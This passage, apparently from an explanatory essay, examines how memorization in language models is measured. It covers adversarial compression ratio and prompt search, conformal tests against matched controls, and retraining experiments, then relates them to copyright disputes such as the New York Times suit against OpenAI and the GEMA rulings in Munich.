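| *Hamlet* line | 12 | 4 | 3 | 48 | 60 |
| Book passage | 300 | 50 | 6 | 1,200 | 748 |

Only the book passage needs more bits than its prompt could hold, so part of it must have come from the model. General knowledge of English cannot explain the shortfall for a passage that long, because the figure of 4 bits per token already accounts for that knowledge.

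The *Hamlet* prompt would have to use 80% of its capacity, or 12 bits per token, to encode the line. The searches on random strings reached only about 3 bits per token, so it is far more likely that the model had stored the line and the prompt only triggered it. Brunson's and Gretzky's lines would need 4 to 5 bits per prompt token, which seems achievable with an ordinary search. The small difference between their ratios is not informative.

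Cherepanova and Zou's experiments suggest that searches with real tokens seldom reach a ratio of target length to prompt length far above 1. With 20-token prompts on the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, they produced 71% of targets of up to ten tokens, but fewer than 10% of targets longer than 22 tokens, for which success would mean a ratio above 1. Many of their sentences came from Wikipedia and news headlines and may have been in the training data, so the rate for unseen text could be lower. But they tried only one prompt length for most targets and stopped each search after 1,000 steps, and more effort would raise the success rate.

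Most of the evidence in the ACR paper lies in the range where the prompt itself could supply the text. The famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17 on Pythia-1.4B and 1.56 on Pythia 12B, so for many of them the prompt had room for the whole text several times over. By contrast, a short prompt could not supply Llama 3.1's copy of *Harry Potter*. That model's larger vocabulary allows about 17 bits per token, so even a 100-token prompt could hold only about 1,700 bits, while the novel needs around 300,000 at 3 bits per token.

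## Whether the model recalls the text or infers it

A very high ACR shows that the prompt did not contain the text, but the model may have inferred the text instead of recalling it. For example, the numbers from 1 to 1,000 have an ACR of roughly 100 or more, but a model that can count can produce them without a stored copy.

Schwarzschild and colleagues set such prompts aside, but that is not enough, because a lot of ordinary web text is almost as predictable as counting.

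### Five kinds of predictable text

Number sequences, alphabets and multiplication tables follow a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can write them out. Repeated phrases are similar, because after a few repetitions of "I love you", the most likely continuation is another "I love you".

A standard software licence, like other templates, appears in many documents, often with only the name and year changed. A model that completes one project's licence has memorized the standard wording, but it may not have seen that project's copy.

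A model can also infer a formulaic sentence. One of the few Wikipedia sentences that counted as memorized in the ACR experiments was "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." If a model has read many such sentences about other buildings, it needs little more than the name to write this one. An ordinary passage can also have a likely ending, such as the placeholder name "John Doe" in a sentence about an unknown culprit.

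The table gives the result each definition should produce for these texts, derived from the definitions rather than measured. The entries assume the text is in the training data, because ACR, discoverable memorization and counterfactual memorization apply only to such texts.

| Text | ACR, threshold 1 | Discoverable | Counterfactual | Saved bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from 1 to 1,000 | Memorized | Memorized | Near 0 | Near 0 if the reference model can count |
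| One phrase repeated many times | Memorized if long enough | Memorized | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Standard licence with a new name | Usually memorized | Memorized | Near 0, because other copies remain | Near 0 if the reference model saw other copies, otherwise large |
| Formulaic sentence | Sometimes memorized | Depends on where the tester cuts the sentence | Low | Small, mostly for the name |
| Ordinary passage with a likely ending | Usually not memorized | Memorized if only the ending has to match | Low | Near 0 for the ending |

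ACR does better than the prefix test on likely endings because its prompt has to produce the whole passage, including the unpredictable part, while the prefix test gives the model everything except the ending. Both tests have the same weakness on the other kinds of text. They use only one model's output, and a model that can infer a text gives the same output as one that has stored it.

Counterfactual memorization and saved bits avoid this weakness because they compare the model with one that has not seen the text. But the comparison model must be about as capable as the one under test. A small reference model that cannot count would need thousands of bits to encode the number sequence, so the larger model's ability to count would look like memorization. Researchers can calculate exactly how many bits general knowledge saves only for an invented language, such as the one Wang and colleagues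 used.

### Paraphrases that still compress

Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that "we never observe compression of non-training data". Their own paraphrased quotations may be a counterexample. These had an average compression ratio of 0.68, but 11% of them could still be reproduced on Pythia-1.4B with a prompt shorter than the paraphrase itself.

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not report how far each paraphrase is from its source, so the 11% could be entirely near-copies of training text or entirely false positives.

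None of the news sentences had a prompt shorter than itself, so the paraphrases seem to have been easier to elicit. The model's memory of the original may make a paraphrase easier to elicit, or short, balanced sayings may be easier to elicit than news prose whether or not the model has seen them. Running the search on new sayings that have no famous original could distinguish between these explanations.

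### Passages removed from the training data

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models can infer text by deleting passages from the training data and training again. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave the model 25 of the first 50 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which greedy decoding produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 passages this way.

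Next they removed those passages from the training data, trained a new model of the same size on what remained, and repeated the test. They used four filters. The mildest deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The others deleted any 50-token stretch of the data that shared a shorter run of consecutive tokens with one of the passages. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, the results were:

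| Stretches deleted from the training data | Approximate share of tokens deleted | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| Any sharing a run of 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Any sharing a run of 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Any sharing a run of 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

So the model could still complete about 60,700 of the passages with every exact copy of them removed. Rates were similar for the other model sizes, though somewhat higher for the smallest.

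Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in 2025 as one of ten in a single training run of OLMo-2-1B. Their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having seen them verbatim. The two rates come from different models and data, so the higher one does not show that the effect has grown.

### Whether near-duplicates explain the result

Cooper and colleagues object that the model still learns the deleted passages from near-duplicates, which Liu and colleagues did not remove. On this view, a model that completes a passage from the US Constitution after one exact copy is removed from its training data is recalling it from the other copies.

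Much of the evidence for this reply comes from Liu and colleagues' own work. They took six passages that a retrained model still completed, two for each of three filters, and found close neighbours of all six in the training data. The neighbours of a passage from the Sixth Amendment were other copies with small differences in wording or capitalization. The filter results also support the reply, since deleting text that shared a run of 20 tokens removed about four fifths of the completions that had survived the exact filter.

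Still, "near-duplicate" means two rather different things here. Liu and colleagues counted a neighbour as close if it was fewer than 20 token edits away, a loose standard for 50 tokens. For a web page announcing "a selection of articles" on one topic, the neighbours were the same announcement for other topics, such as Sufi texts. The model had learned the template from them and could copy the new topic from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues usually allow five edits in 50 tokens. At that tolerance, whether such pages count as copies of each other depends on how often they mention the topic.

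Near-duplicates explain even less of what survived the strictest filter, which left about 1,650 passages. The examples are mostly patterns, such as the ten times table, an index of the letters of the alphabet, and a heading repeated over and over. One was a list of US presidents with their dates in office, which the model continued correctly from John Adams to James Madison. The filter had deleted every stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage like this, but the model could have learned the names and dates from differently worded text. Continuing the list that way would be neither inference from a rule, as counting is, nor recall of a stored passage.

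Liu and colleagues say they found no case of creative generalization, meaning a completion that went beyond rebuilding nearby text or continuing a recognizable pattern. They mainly conclude that runs of matching tokens are a poor way to define whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues largely agree, since they also treat near-duplicates as members of the training data. The two groups still disagree about whether the experiment makes a successful completion weaker evidence of memorization.

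A second experiment by Liu and colleagues makes membership harder to define. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a newspaper excerpt and a tweet, and generated up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one variant, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After a little extra training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete the tweet word for word. None of the altered versions was within a few edits of the tweet, so it would count as a non-member under a rule that allows five edits in 50 tokens, even though the model had plainly learned it in training.

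### How a matched comparison works

The experiments above use retraining to find out what a model can infer. Cooper and colleagues propose a cheaper method that keeps the model fixed and compares the target with matched controls, which are texts of the same kind that the model cannot have memorized. They call it a conformal test, after a family of statistical methods based on ranks. It has five steps:

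1. Choose the target and collect N controls. The controls should match the target in source, format, length and anything else that could affect the result, but neither they nor their near-duplicates may be in the training data.
2. Fix the procedure before seeing any results. This includes the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts, and a score for which a higher value means that the model produces the text more easily.
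3. Score the target and all the controls in exactly the same way.
4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the target) / (N + 1).
5. Claim memorization only if p is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance, such as 5%.

The formula works because, if the target were another non-member of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 5% would be at most 5%. The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. Ties count against the target, which can only make the test more cautious.

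A low p supports the claim that the model produces the target more easily than we would expect for a non-member of that kind. The best explanation is then that the target, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training data and that the model memorized it. The number of controls limits the strength of this claim, because with N controls p cannot fall below 1/(N + 1). With 199 controls, the minimum is 0.005. A tester who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999.

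A high p is not evidence against memorization. The prompts may have failed to get the model to produce the text, or the text may be both memorized and easy to infer. For example, a model that has memorized the numbers from 1 to 1,000 and can also count will do no better on that sequence than on an unfamiliar counting sequence.

The false-positive rate also applies to each quotation separately. If a tester checks 100 quotations at 5% and the model has memorized none of them, about five will pass by chance. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5%, the usual correction requires p to be at most 0.0005 for each quotation, which takes at least 1,999 controls.

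### What the comparison shows on real text

The "repeat after me" prompt is a useful check because repeating a text from the prompt is obviously not evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and 3,000 entries from after its cutoff. The model repeated 70.1% of the training texts exactly and 70.6% of the unseen ones. A tester who had run only the training texts could have reported a very high rate of memorization. Because the controls show nearly the same rate for unseen texts, no special rule is needed to exclude such prompts.

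The same reasoning applies to repeated phrases. Cooper and colleagues informally compared, on Llama 3.1 70B, "I love you" and "green pizza telescope", each repeated several times. The model continued both with high probability, although only the first is a phrase people use. They have not tested such text at scale.

For ordinary text, the Wikipedia test on OLMo 2 32B gave rates of 7.54% for training passages against 1.84% for unseen ones at ten tokens, and 0.74% against 0.04% at fifty. The lower figure in each pair is the conformal test's floor, the false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee. At ten tokens, it comes from 91 matches among the 5,000 controls, plus one for the target. The rate for unseen text was therefore about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate at ten tokens. This comparison does not identify which of the matching training passages the model had memorized.

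Greedy decoding shows only whether the model reproduces a passage, so Cooper and colleagues also scored each passage by its probability. They set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, which meant a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because many unseen continuations were also very probable. A 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about 0.000009. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations counted as memorized, compared with 1.06% of the ten-token ones, even though the model reproduced long passages far less often.

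The 0.04% floor comes from a single control that contained text from before the cutoff. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such controls among the 5,000, and ten of these had some of the highest scores. At the strictest false-positive rate, removing the 12 raised the share of passages counted as memorized from 0.44% to 3.06%. A recent date is therefore not enough to show that a text is a valid control.

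Contaminated controls make the test too cautious, but poorly matched ones can make it too lenient, which is the more serious error in a dispute. If the controls are harder to predict than the target would be as an unseen text, the threshold will be too low and the test will accept more false claims. Sometimes no good match exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and cannot write new ones. A tester can use other unseen mysteries instead but has to disclose this, because the result then shows only that the story is easier for the model to predict than those mysteries.

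Templates cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the target is the sentence about the Burton, and the controls are similar sentences about buildings whose articles appeared after the cutoff. If the tester accepts these controls as non-members, they will probably score about as high as the target, and the test will not support any claim. If the tester rejects them as near-duplicates because only the name differs, the remaining controls will be ordinary sentences, and the target may pass easily. The tester therefore has to decide before the test how different two texts must be to count as different.

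### Applying it to the shortest prompt

The ratio can serve as the score in a matched comparison, which replaces the fixed threshold of 1. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a famous quotation has 20 tokens and the search finds a 16-token prompt for it, a ratio of 1.25. The tester collects 199 quotations of similar length from speeches and interviews published after the model's cutoff, and runs the same search on each with the same limits. Eleven of them have a ratio of 1.25 or more. Then

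p = (1 + 11) / (199 + 1) = 0.06

and the tester cannot claim memorization at a false-positive rate of 5%, although the quotation counts as memorized under a threshold of 1. At most nine controls could have reached 1.25 for the claim to stand. If the search had found a five-token prompt instead, the ratio would be 4. With no control that high, p would be 0.005, which would support the claim.

Prompt lengths are whole numbers, so many quotations will have exactly the same ratio. Each tie counts against the target, which makes the test somewhat more conservative with ACR than with probabilities. The controls need to match the target's length, since Schwarzschild and colleagues found that longer texts can reach higher ratios.

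The published results for Pythia-1.4B show how much depends on the choice of controls. With the 100 paraphrases as controls, a famous quotation with a ratio just above 1 would have a p of about 12/101, or 0.12, because 11 of the paraphrases also have a ratio above 1. With news sentences as controls, p would be 1/101, or about 0.01, assuming there were also 100 of them, because none had a ratio above 1. The same quotation would therefore pass at 5% against news sentences but fail against paraphrases. Paraphrases are probably too close to the training data to be fair controls, and news sentences differ from quotations in style, so new quotations would be better than either.

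Cooper and colleagues make a similar criticism of the original ACR experiments. The random strings and news sentences used as controls did not match the famous quotations. The controls were also run only on Pythia, while the unlearning results came from Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5.

Their own work does not fill this gap, because they report only one check of ACR on unseen text, the remark by Jalen Brunson. With that remark as the only control, the p-value for Wayne Gretzky's line is 1/2, the lowest possible with one control. A single control is also too few to estimate how often unseen text has a ratio above 1.

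Running the comparison properly would take a lot of computing time. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that, for models with fewer than 7 billion weights, the search on one graphics processor takes a few minutes for highly compressible text and around ten hours in the worst case, when it has to try very long prompts. The search is usually slow for unseen text, so 199 controls could take up to about 2,000 hours.

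## Whether the shortest prompt can be found

Most of those 2,000 hours would go into failed searches for short prompts. These failures also matter for the result, because ACR depends on the *shortest* prompt that works, and a tester can be sure of having found it only after ruling out every shorter one.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ prompts of k tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000, about the size of Pythia's, that makes 2.5 billion prompts of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. Even at a million prompts a second, it would take about four years to show that nothing shorter than a given four-token prompt produces the target, and nearly 200,000 years to show the same for a five-token prompt.

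A cleverer method may exist, but probably not one that always works quickly. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask whether any prompt within a length limit makes a given transformer (the type of network behind current language models) write a required answer under greedy decoding. They prove that deciding this is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them efficiently in every case.

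The proof builds a transformer from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the goal is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The tokens in the prompt stand for the variables that are true, and the model writes each token of the answer only if the corresponding condition holds. Finding a prompt that produces the whole answer therefore solves the puzzle.

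This result concerns the hardest cases, and the proof uses specially built transformers, so a model trained on English may be easier to search. In the version of the proof for sampled output, the prompt can be many times longer than the answer, while ACR mostly concerns prompts shorter than the target. Yu and colleagues add that their result does not extend to searches that stop at a locally best prompt, as every practical search does.

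Satvaty and colleagues compare ACR to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every text. ACR is computable in principle, because a tester has to run only a finite number of prompts, each for a fixed number of tokens. But Pass (2026) notes in *The Value of a Prompt* that the only known way to compute the shortest prompt's length is to list all the prompts, which takes exponential time. Computing a text's code length takes only one run of the model over the text.

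### How MiniPrompt searches

Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore estimate the shortest prompt with MiniPrompt, which tries one prompt length at a time:

1. Start with five tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
2. Improve them for up to 200 steps, stopping early if the model produces the target.
3. After a success, start again with one token fewer. After a failure, start again with five tokens more.
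4. Each time the prompt gets longer, allow 20% more steps, since longer prompts usually need them.
5. Stop when the next length is no longer than one that has failed, or no shorter than one that has worked. Report the shortest prompt that worked.

Here is how a run might go for a target of 12 tokens:

| Prompt length | Step limit | Result | Next length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | Fails | 10 |
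| 10 | 240 | Works | 9 |
| 9 | 240 | Works | 8 |
| 8 | 240 | Works | 7 |
| 7 | 240 | Fails | None: 12 is longer than 8, which worked |

MiniPrompt reports a prompt of eight tokens, so the ratio is 12/8 = 1.5. It never tries six tokens, because under its search rule a failure at seven rules out anything shorter. The search at each length also starts from new random tokens, so the search at seven makes no use of the eight-token prompt that worked.

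MiniPrompt uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to improve a prompt of a given length. GCG tries to reduce the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the target a high probability after the prompt. At each step, it uses the model's gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would reduce the loss most at each position, and shortlists them. It then makes a batch of copies of the prompt and, in each copy, replaces the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist. Finally, it runs the model on every copy and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

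The gradient only estimates the effect of a swap, so GCG has to test the candidates. Since each step changes a single token, the search can also get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, even when a very different prompt would work.

### What a failed search leaves open

In the example, the eight-token prompt proves that the ratio is at least 1.5. The search did not find a seven-token prompt in 240 steps, but one may exist, so the ratio could be higher. Every reported ratio is therefore only a lower limit.

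Luck therefore affects the result. Suppose a seven-token prompt exists and a single run has a 20% chance of finding it. MiniPrompt tries each length once, so it will miss this prompt four times out of five. Ten runs from different random starts would find it about 89% of the time, and finding it would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 1.71. A text with a ratio near 1 can count as memorized in one search and not in another. Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged their results over many texts but not over repeated searches, so it is unknown how much luck changes the results.

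The choice of search method also affects which texts count as memorized. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared GCG with random search, which works the same way but draws replacement tokens from the whole vocabulary instead of a shortlist. They wanted to check that their results did not simply reflect gradients being more informative for some texts than for others. The share of quotations judged memorized fell from 47% with GCG to 35% with random search. The model and the 100 quotations were the same in both runs, so at least 12 of the verdicts depended on the search method alone.

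A text can therefore seem less memorized just because its short prompts are harder to find. This complicates comparisons between models as well as between texts. For example, after the attempt to make Llama 2 forget the *Harry Potter* texts, the search found short prompts for slightly fewer of them. The model may have lost some of the text, or the retraining may have made short prompts harder to find.

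A stronger search would reduce these errors, but it would also find shorter prompts for unseen text, which could make the usual threshold of 1 unreliable. By the earlier capacity estimate, a prompt could in principle encode an ordinary sentence almost four times its own length. If real prompts can come anywhere near that, a perfect search would give most ordinary sentences a ratio above 1, whether or not the model had memorized them. The threshold may have worked on Pythia partly because MiniPrompt is a weak search. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the search method and the number of steps.

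### Prompts that pass the test but do not work

A prompt gives a lower limit on the ratio only if it makes the model write the target. Cooper and colleagues found that the code released with the ACR paper does not check this the way the definition requires.

The definition uses greedy decoding, in which the model repeatedly writes its most probable next token after the prompt and its own earlier output. The released code instead uses *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the prompt and the whole target together and checks whether its most probable next token matches the target at each position. With exact arithmetic, the two tests would always agree, because greedy decoding writes the target exactly when the model's first choice is correct at every position.

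However, teacher forcing and ordinary generation round numbers differently, because teacher forcing processes the whole text in one pass, while generation works token by token and reuses stored intermediate results. The difference is tiny and usually harmless. But MiniPrompt stops as soon as the correct token is the model's first choice at every position, and at the last position to become correct, that token may be only slightly more probable than the runner-up. If their probabilities are 0.4001 and 0.4000, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then generates the wrong token, and everything after it may diverge from the target.

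Cooper and colleagues ran the code on eight targets with Llama 2 13B and eight with its chat version. In 11 of the 16 runs, the prompt that the code marked as successful did not reproduce the target under greedy decoding. The code generates text from each prompt it marks as successful, but it logs the text without comparing it with the target.

They checked only their own runs. They do not claim that the published results contain this error, because they have not seen the outputs behind those results. Sixteen runs on two related models are also too few to estimate how often the error happens. If the error did affect the published ratios, it would have made them too high, whereas an incomplete search makes them too low. A ratio from the released code is therefore not a reliable lower limit until someone has run the prompt and compared the output with the original text.

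That check takes little compute, and the search could continue until the prompt passes it. Cooper and colleagues instead kept teacher forcing and adopted the looser rule they used for Gretzky's line and Brunson's remark. This rule is equivalent to searching until GCG's loss falls to about 0.105, which avoids very small margins in most positions.

A prompt with a very small margin is also weak evidence in a dispute, because it may work on one side's computer and fail on the other's.

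### Computing time and access

The published times of a few minutes to ten hours per text are for smaller models on one NVIDIA RTX A4000 processor. For models with 7 billion weights or more, Schwarzschild and colleagues report similar times on four of these processors. The largest model they tested had 12 billion weights, about a sixth the size of Llama 3.1 70B.

The 20% rule makes long targets much more expensive. Suppose the tester only wants to know whether the ratio is above 1, and so stops when the prompt is as long as the target. If every shorter prompt fails, MiniPrompt uses this many steps:

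| Target, in tokens | Prompt lengths tried | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 to 15 | 728 |
| 50 | 5 to 45 | 4,160 |
| 100 | 5 to 95 | 30,948 |
| 200 | 5 to 195 | about 1.2 million |

For a 100,000-token novel treated as a single target, the number of steps would have nearly 1,600 digits, so a tester would have to change the rule or divide the book.

Dividing the novel into passages of 50 tokens gives 2,000 targets. If every search took five minutes, the whole book would take about a week on one processor. If every search took ten hours, it would take more than two years on one processor, or on four processors for a model with at least 7 billion weights. The searches can run in parallel, so a tester with enough hardware could finish much sooner. Matched controls would add to the computation. The prefix test needs only one generation of 50 tokens for each passage.

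GCG also needs the model's weights, because it computes gradients. Random search does not need gradients, but it needs the probability of the target after each prompt to decide which prompt to keep. If a company returns only generated text, an outside tester can use neither method and would need the company's cooperation or a different kind of search.

### A sparse substitute for the token search

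The faster substitute for ACR that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 is called the adversarial sparsity ratio. A model turns each token into a vector before processing it. Instead of a sequence of real tokens, their method gives the model a single vector, made by mixing the vectors of several vocabulary tokens in any proportions. It looks for the mixture with the fewest tokens that still makes the model write the target exactly. If k* is that number, then

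adversarial sparsity ratio = √|y| / k*

A 25-token text that needs a mixture of 200 tokens has a ratio of 5/200, or 0.025. As with ACR, a higher value suggests stronger memorization.

The proportions can change by small amounts, so the gradient can guide the search without testing a batch of token swaps at each step. The method begins with an empty mixture and uses the gradient to choose a token to add. It then readjusts the proportions of all the chosen tokens and repeats until the model writes the target. (The published pseudocode chooses the token with the smallest gradient, which is probably a mistake, since the token with the largest gradient should help most.) This is still a one-way search, so it can miss a smaller mixture just as MiniPrompt can miss a shorter prompt.

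Feng and colleagues tested the measure on Pythia-1.4B with the four kinds of text from the ACR paper. It separated many famous quotations from the news articles, while the model's unaided code length did not separate the quotations, news and Wikipedia text well. The measure's correlation with ACR was 0.716, so each accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the large differences between kinds of text, so the two measures could agree less about individual quotations.

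They also compared a model trained on certain facts with one that was not, which the ACR paper did not do. They turned the profiles of TOFU's 200 invented authors into encyclopedia-style articles and left out 20 of them. They repeated the others between 1 and 70 times and mixed them with a million samples of ordinary training data. After training Pythia-1.4B further on this mixture, they searched for sparse prompts that would produce the answers to TOFU's original questions, which are worded differently from the articles.

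For authors whose articles had appeared 20 times, the model needed sparser prompts than before. For the 20 omitted authors, sparsity did not change significantly (p = 0.748), but the answers became significantly more probable (p = 0.00007), even though the model had never seen those facts. Feng and colleagues attribute this rise to patterns in the invented data that the model had learned from the other authors. Sparsity seems to have been unaffected by these patterns, which is an advantage over probability alone. But it could also be too noisy a measure to detect a small change.

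The new ratio is faster to compute than ACR, but it has no natural threshold because it compares the square root of a length with a number of ingredients. Its values in the Pythia test were at most about 0.04. Feng and colleagues say that it is not well calibrated and leave calibration to future work. They chose the square root because it separated memorized from unmemorized texts well, so the separation on their test data is partly a result of that choice. They report no running times, although speed is the main reason for the method.

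A sparse mixture can also carry far more information than a short prompt. Their charts show mixtures of very roughly 200 to 1,000 tokens for the TOFU answers. Choosing which 200 of 50,000 tokens to use can encode about 1,900 bits, before counting the proportions, while a 25-token sentence needs about 100 bits at 4 bits per token. So the limit on sparsity does not prevent the prompt from supplying the whole text, a general weakness of soft prompts. The measure is useful only if unseen texts need larger mixtures, and the published tests that found this use only versions of Pythia-1.4B.

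### Other prompt optimizers

Researchers have also optimized prompts to extract more memorized text, without looking for the shortest prompt. An earlier method by Ozdayi and others learned one soft prompt and placed it before every prefix. *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024) argues that a fixed soft prompt underestimates memorization because it cannot adapt to different prefixes and may even make extraction harder. Its method trains a small transformer to generate a soft prompt for each prefix.

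This design reduces the risk that the prompt supplies the answer. MiniPrompt has the whole target during the search, so it can build hints into the prompt. The generator receives only the prefix, so it can supply the rest of a passage only if it learned that text during training. A tester could rule out that possibility by using passages not in the generator's training set.

*Alpaca against Vicuna* (Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to write instructions for another whose weights are unavailable. The method repeatedly proposes instructions and selects those that make the second model's output overlap more with its training data, while keeping the instructions' own overlap with that data low. The resulting outputs overlapped with the training data 23.7% more than those from the best earlier methods, including prompting with the training text itself. Models trained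 to follow instructions revealed as much of their original training data as the models they were built from, and sometimes more.

The limit on overlap is similar to the penalty that Cooper and colleagues later suggested for ACR, and it makes the instructions less likely to contain the answer. But neither of these methods searches for the shortest prompt, so neither yields an ACR. A tester without the weights still has no established way to estimate one.

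## Which definition fits a copyright dispute

A lawsuit can give testers access that outside researchers lack. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a group of consolidated US cases. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, reports that the publishers' experts ran prompts on models that the public cannot use. Lawyers can therefore choose a definition according to what they need to prove, and a copyright case can raise four separate questions:

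1. Are the weights themselves a copy of the work?
2. Is a particular output a copy of it?
3. How much of the work did the model take?
4. How easily does the text come out?

| Question | Definition that fits best | What ACR can add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as a copy | Probability or saved bits, compared with matched controls | Evidence that the prompt did not supply a long passage |
| Output as a copy | None; compare the output with the work | Nothing |
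| Amount taken | Share of the work's passages that score above the controls | Little, because each passage needs its own search |
| Ease of extraction | Probability of extraction within a stated number of attempts | Only that some prompt works |

A lawyer can compare a chatbot's output with the original text without defining memorization. US courts ask whether the two are substantially similar, which does not require identical wording. The lawyer may still have to show where the text came from, since a chatbot can copy from a web page it has just fetched. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), which summarizes a court filing, OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing ChatGPT's web browsing with its training.

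Lemley and Cooper explain that copying even a small part of a work can infringe in the US if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. An expert therefore has to read the passages as well as count them. Models that have memorized nothing else from a book have often memorized its copyright notice, because many books use the same wording. Copying that notice does not infringe the book's copyright.

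Counterfactual memorization doesn't fit any of the four questions well. It measures what a single training document added, so an article republished on ten websites would score close to zero even if its publisher owned the text of every copy.

### Whether memorizing a book makes the model a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a text is a "copy" of it in the sense of the US Copyright Act, and that it became one during training, before anyone prompted it. They take no position on whether such a copy infringes.

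Their essay responds to people who think the copying happens only when a user writes a prompt. When the *Times* sued in December 2023, it showed ChatGPT continuing its articles for hundreds of words with a few scattered changes, after prompts that ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs. OpenAI called this misuse and said it was not typical of its users. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick must infringe too, because someone could measure it from the right point, translate the number into English, and read that day's *Times*.

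The joke leaves out how much the reader has to know beforehand. The toothpick contributes nothing, so the directions to the right point would have to contain as much information as the article. Lemley and Cooper make a similar point about Microsoft Word, which can produce any *Harry Potter* novel if the user types it in. They care about how much information someone has to put in to get the work out. ACR tries to measure this, which is the best legal argument for it.

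Lemley and Cooper still reach a narrower conclusion than Cooper and Grimmelmann. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed," roughly meaning stored stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. This puts the works a model trained on into three groups:

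- **Works that come out reliably.** Llama 3.1 70B writes nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short prompt, and hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its first sentence. A court would probably find copies of both in the weights.
- **Works that never come out.** Lemley and Cooper see no copy of *Sandman Slim* in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current methods can show.
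- **Works that come out only occasionally, after hundreds or thousands of attempts.** The model has memorized these in the technical sense, but Lemley and Cooper think there is probably no copy in the legal sense.

They argue that if it takes 1,000 attempts to extract a passage, the other 999 produce different text. Nobody would say the weights stored those 999 texts in advance, because a model that can run on a single computer would then have to store more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It therefore seems wrong to say the weights stored the one text that matches. On this view, the model has the ingredients, and the copy exists only when the model writes it.

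Lemley and Cooper call their conclusion tentative and raise the main difficulty with it themselves. The matching text might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million. A thousand more attempts would then probably produce the match again but none of the others. This seems to me a good reason to think the weights store the matching text in a way they do not store the others.

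The boundary between the groups also depends on the decoding method. A passage with a 0.1% chance under sampling may still be more probable than any alternative, in which case beam search can return it every time. Whether the weights contain a copy could then depend on which decoder the expert used. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will also change as extraction research improves.

A developer could avoid liability even if a court found that the weights were a copy. A judge might treat a copy that nobody can practically extract as too trivial to matter, or as fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses. Otherwise the consequences could be severe. The *Times* has asked for the destruction of models that contain its works, and companies that publish their weights would be especially at risk, because every download would make another copy.

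Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule that considers only a model's outputs, but they doubt that current law supports it. The US Copyright Office has taken the opposite position, that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy.

### What courts have decided about the weights

The Munich Regional Court was the first to rule that a model's weights contained copies. GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, had sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court largely upheld GEMA's claims on 11 November 2025.

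Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court was convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated both the memorization in the model and the output as acts of reproduction. An exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data, but not the training itself.

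According to PwC's *LG München*, the court inferred memorization by comparing the lyrics in the training data with the outputs, and ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. This is an extraction test without controls, but it is probably reliable for whole songs, because if a ten-token request returned a 200-token lyric exactly, the ACR would be at least 20 without any search for a shorter prompt.

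The test would be less reliable for a few lines of a conventional love song. A model that hadn't memorized the lines could more plausibly produce them by prediction than by chance, and once it has written a chorus, it can easily repeat it.

In July 2026, Rath reported in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that the same court had ordered the AI music company Suno to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges considered academic research on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail. They counted memorization in the model as one of four separate infringements.

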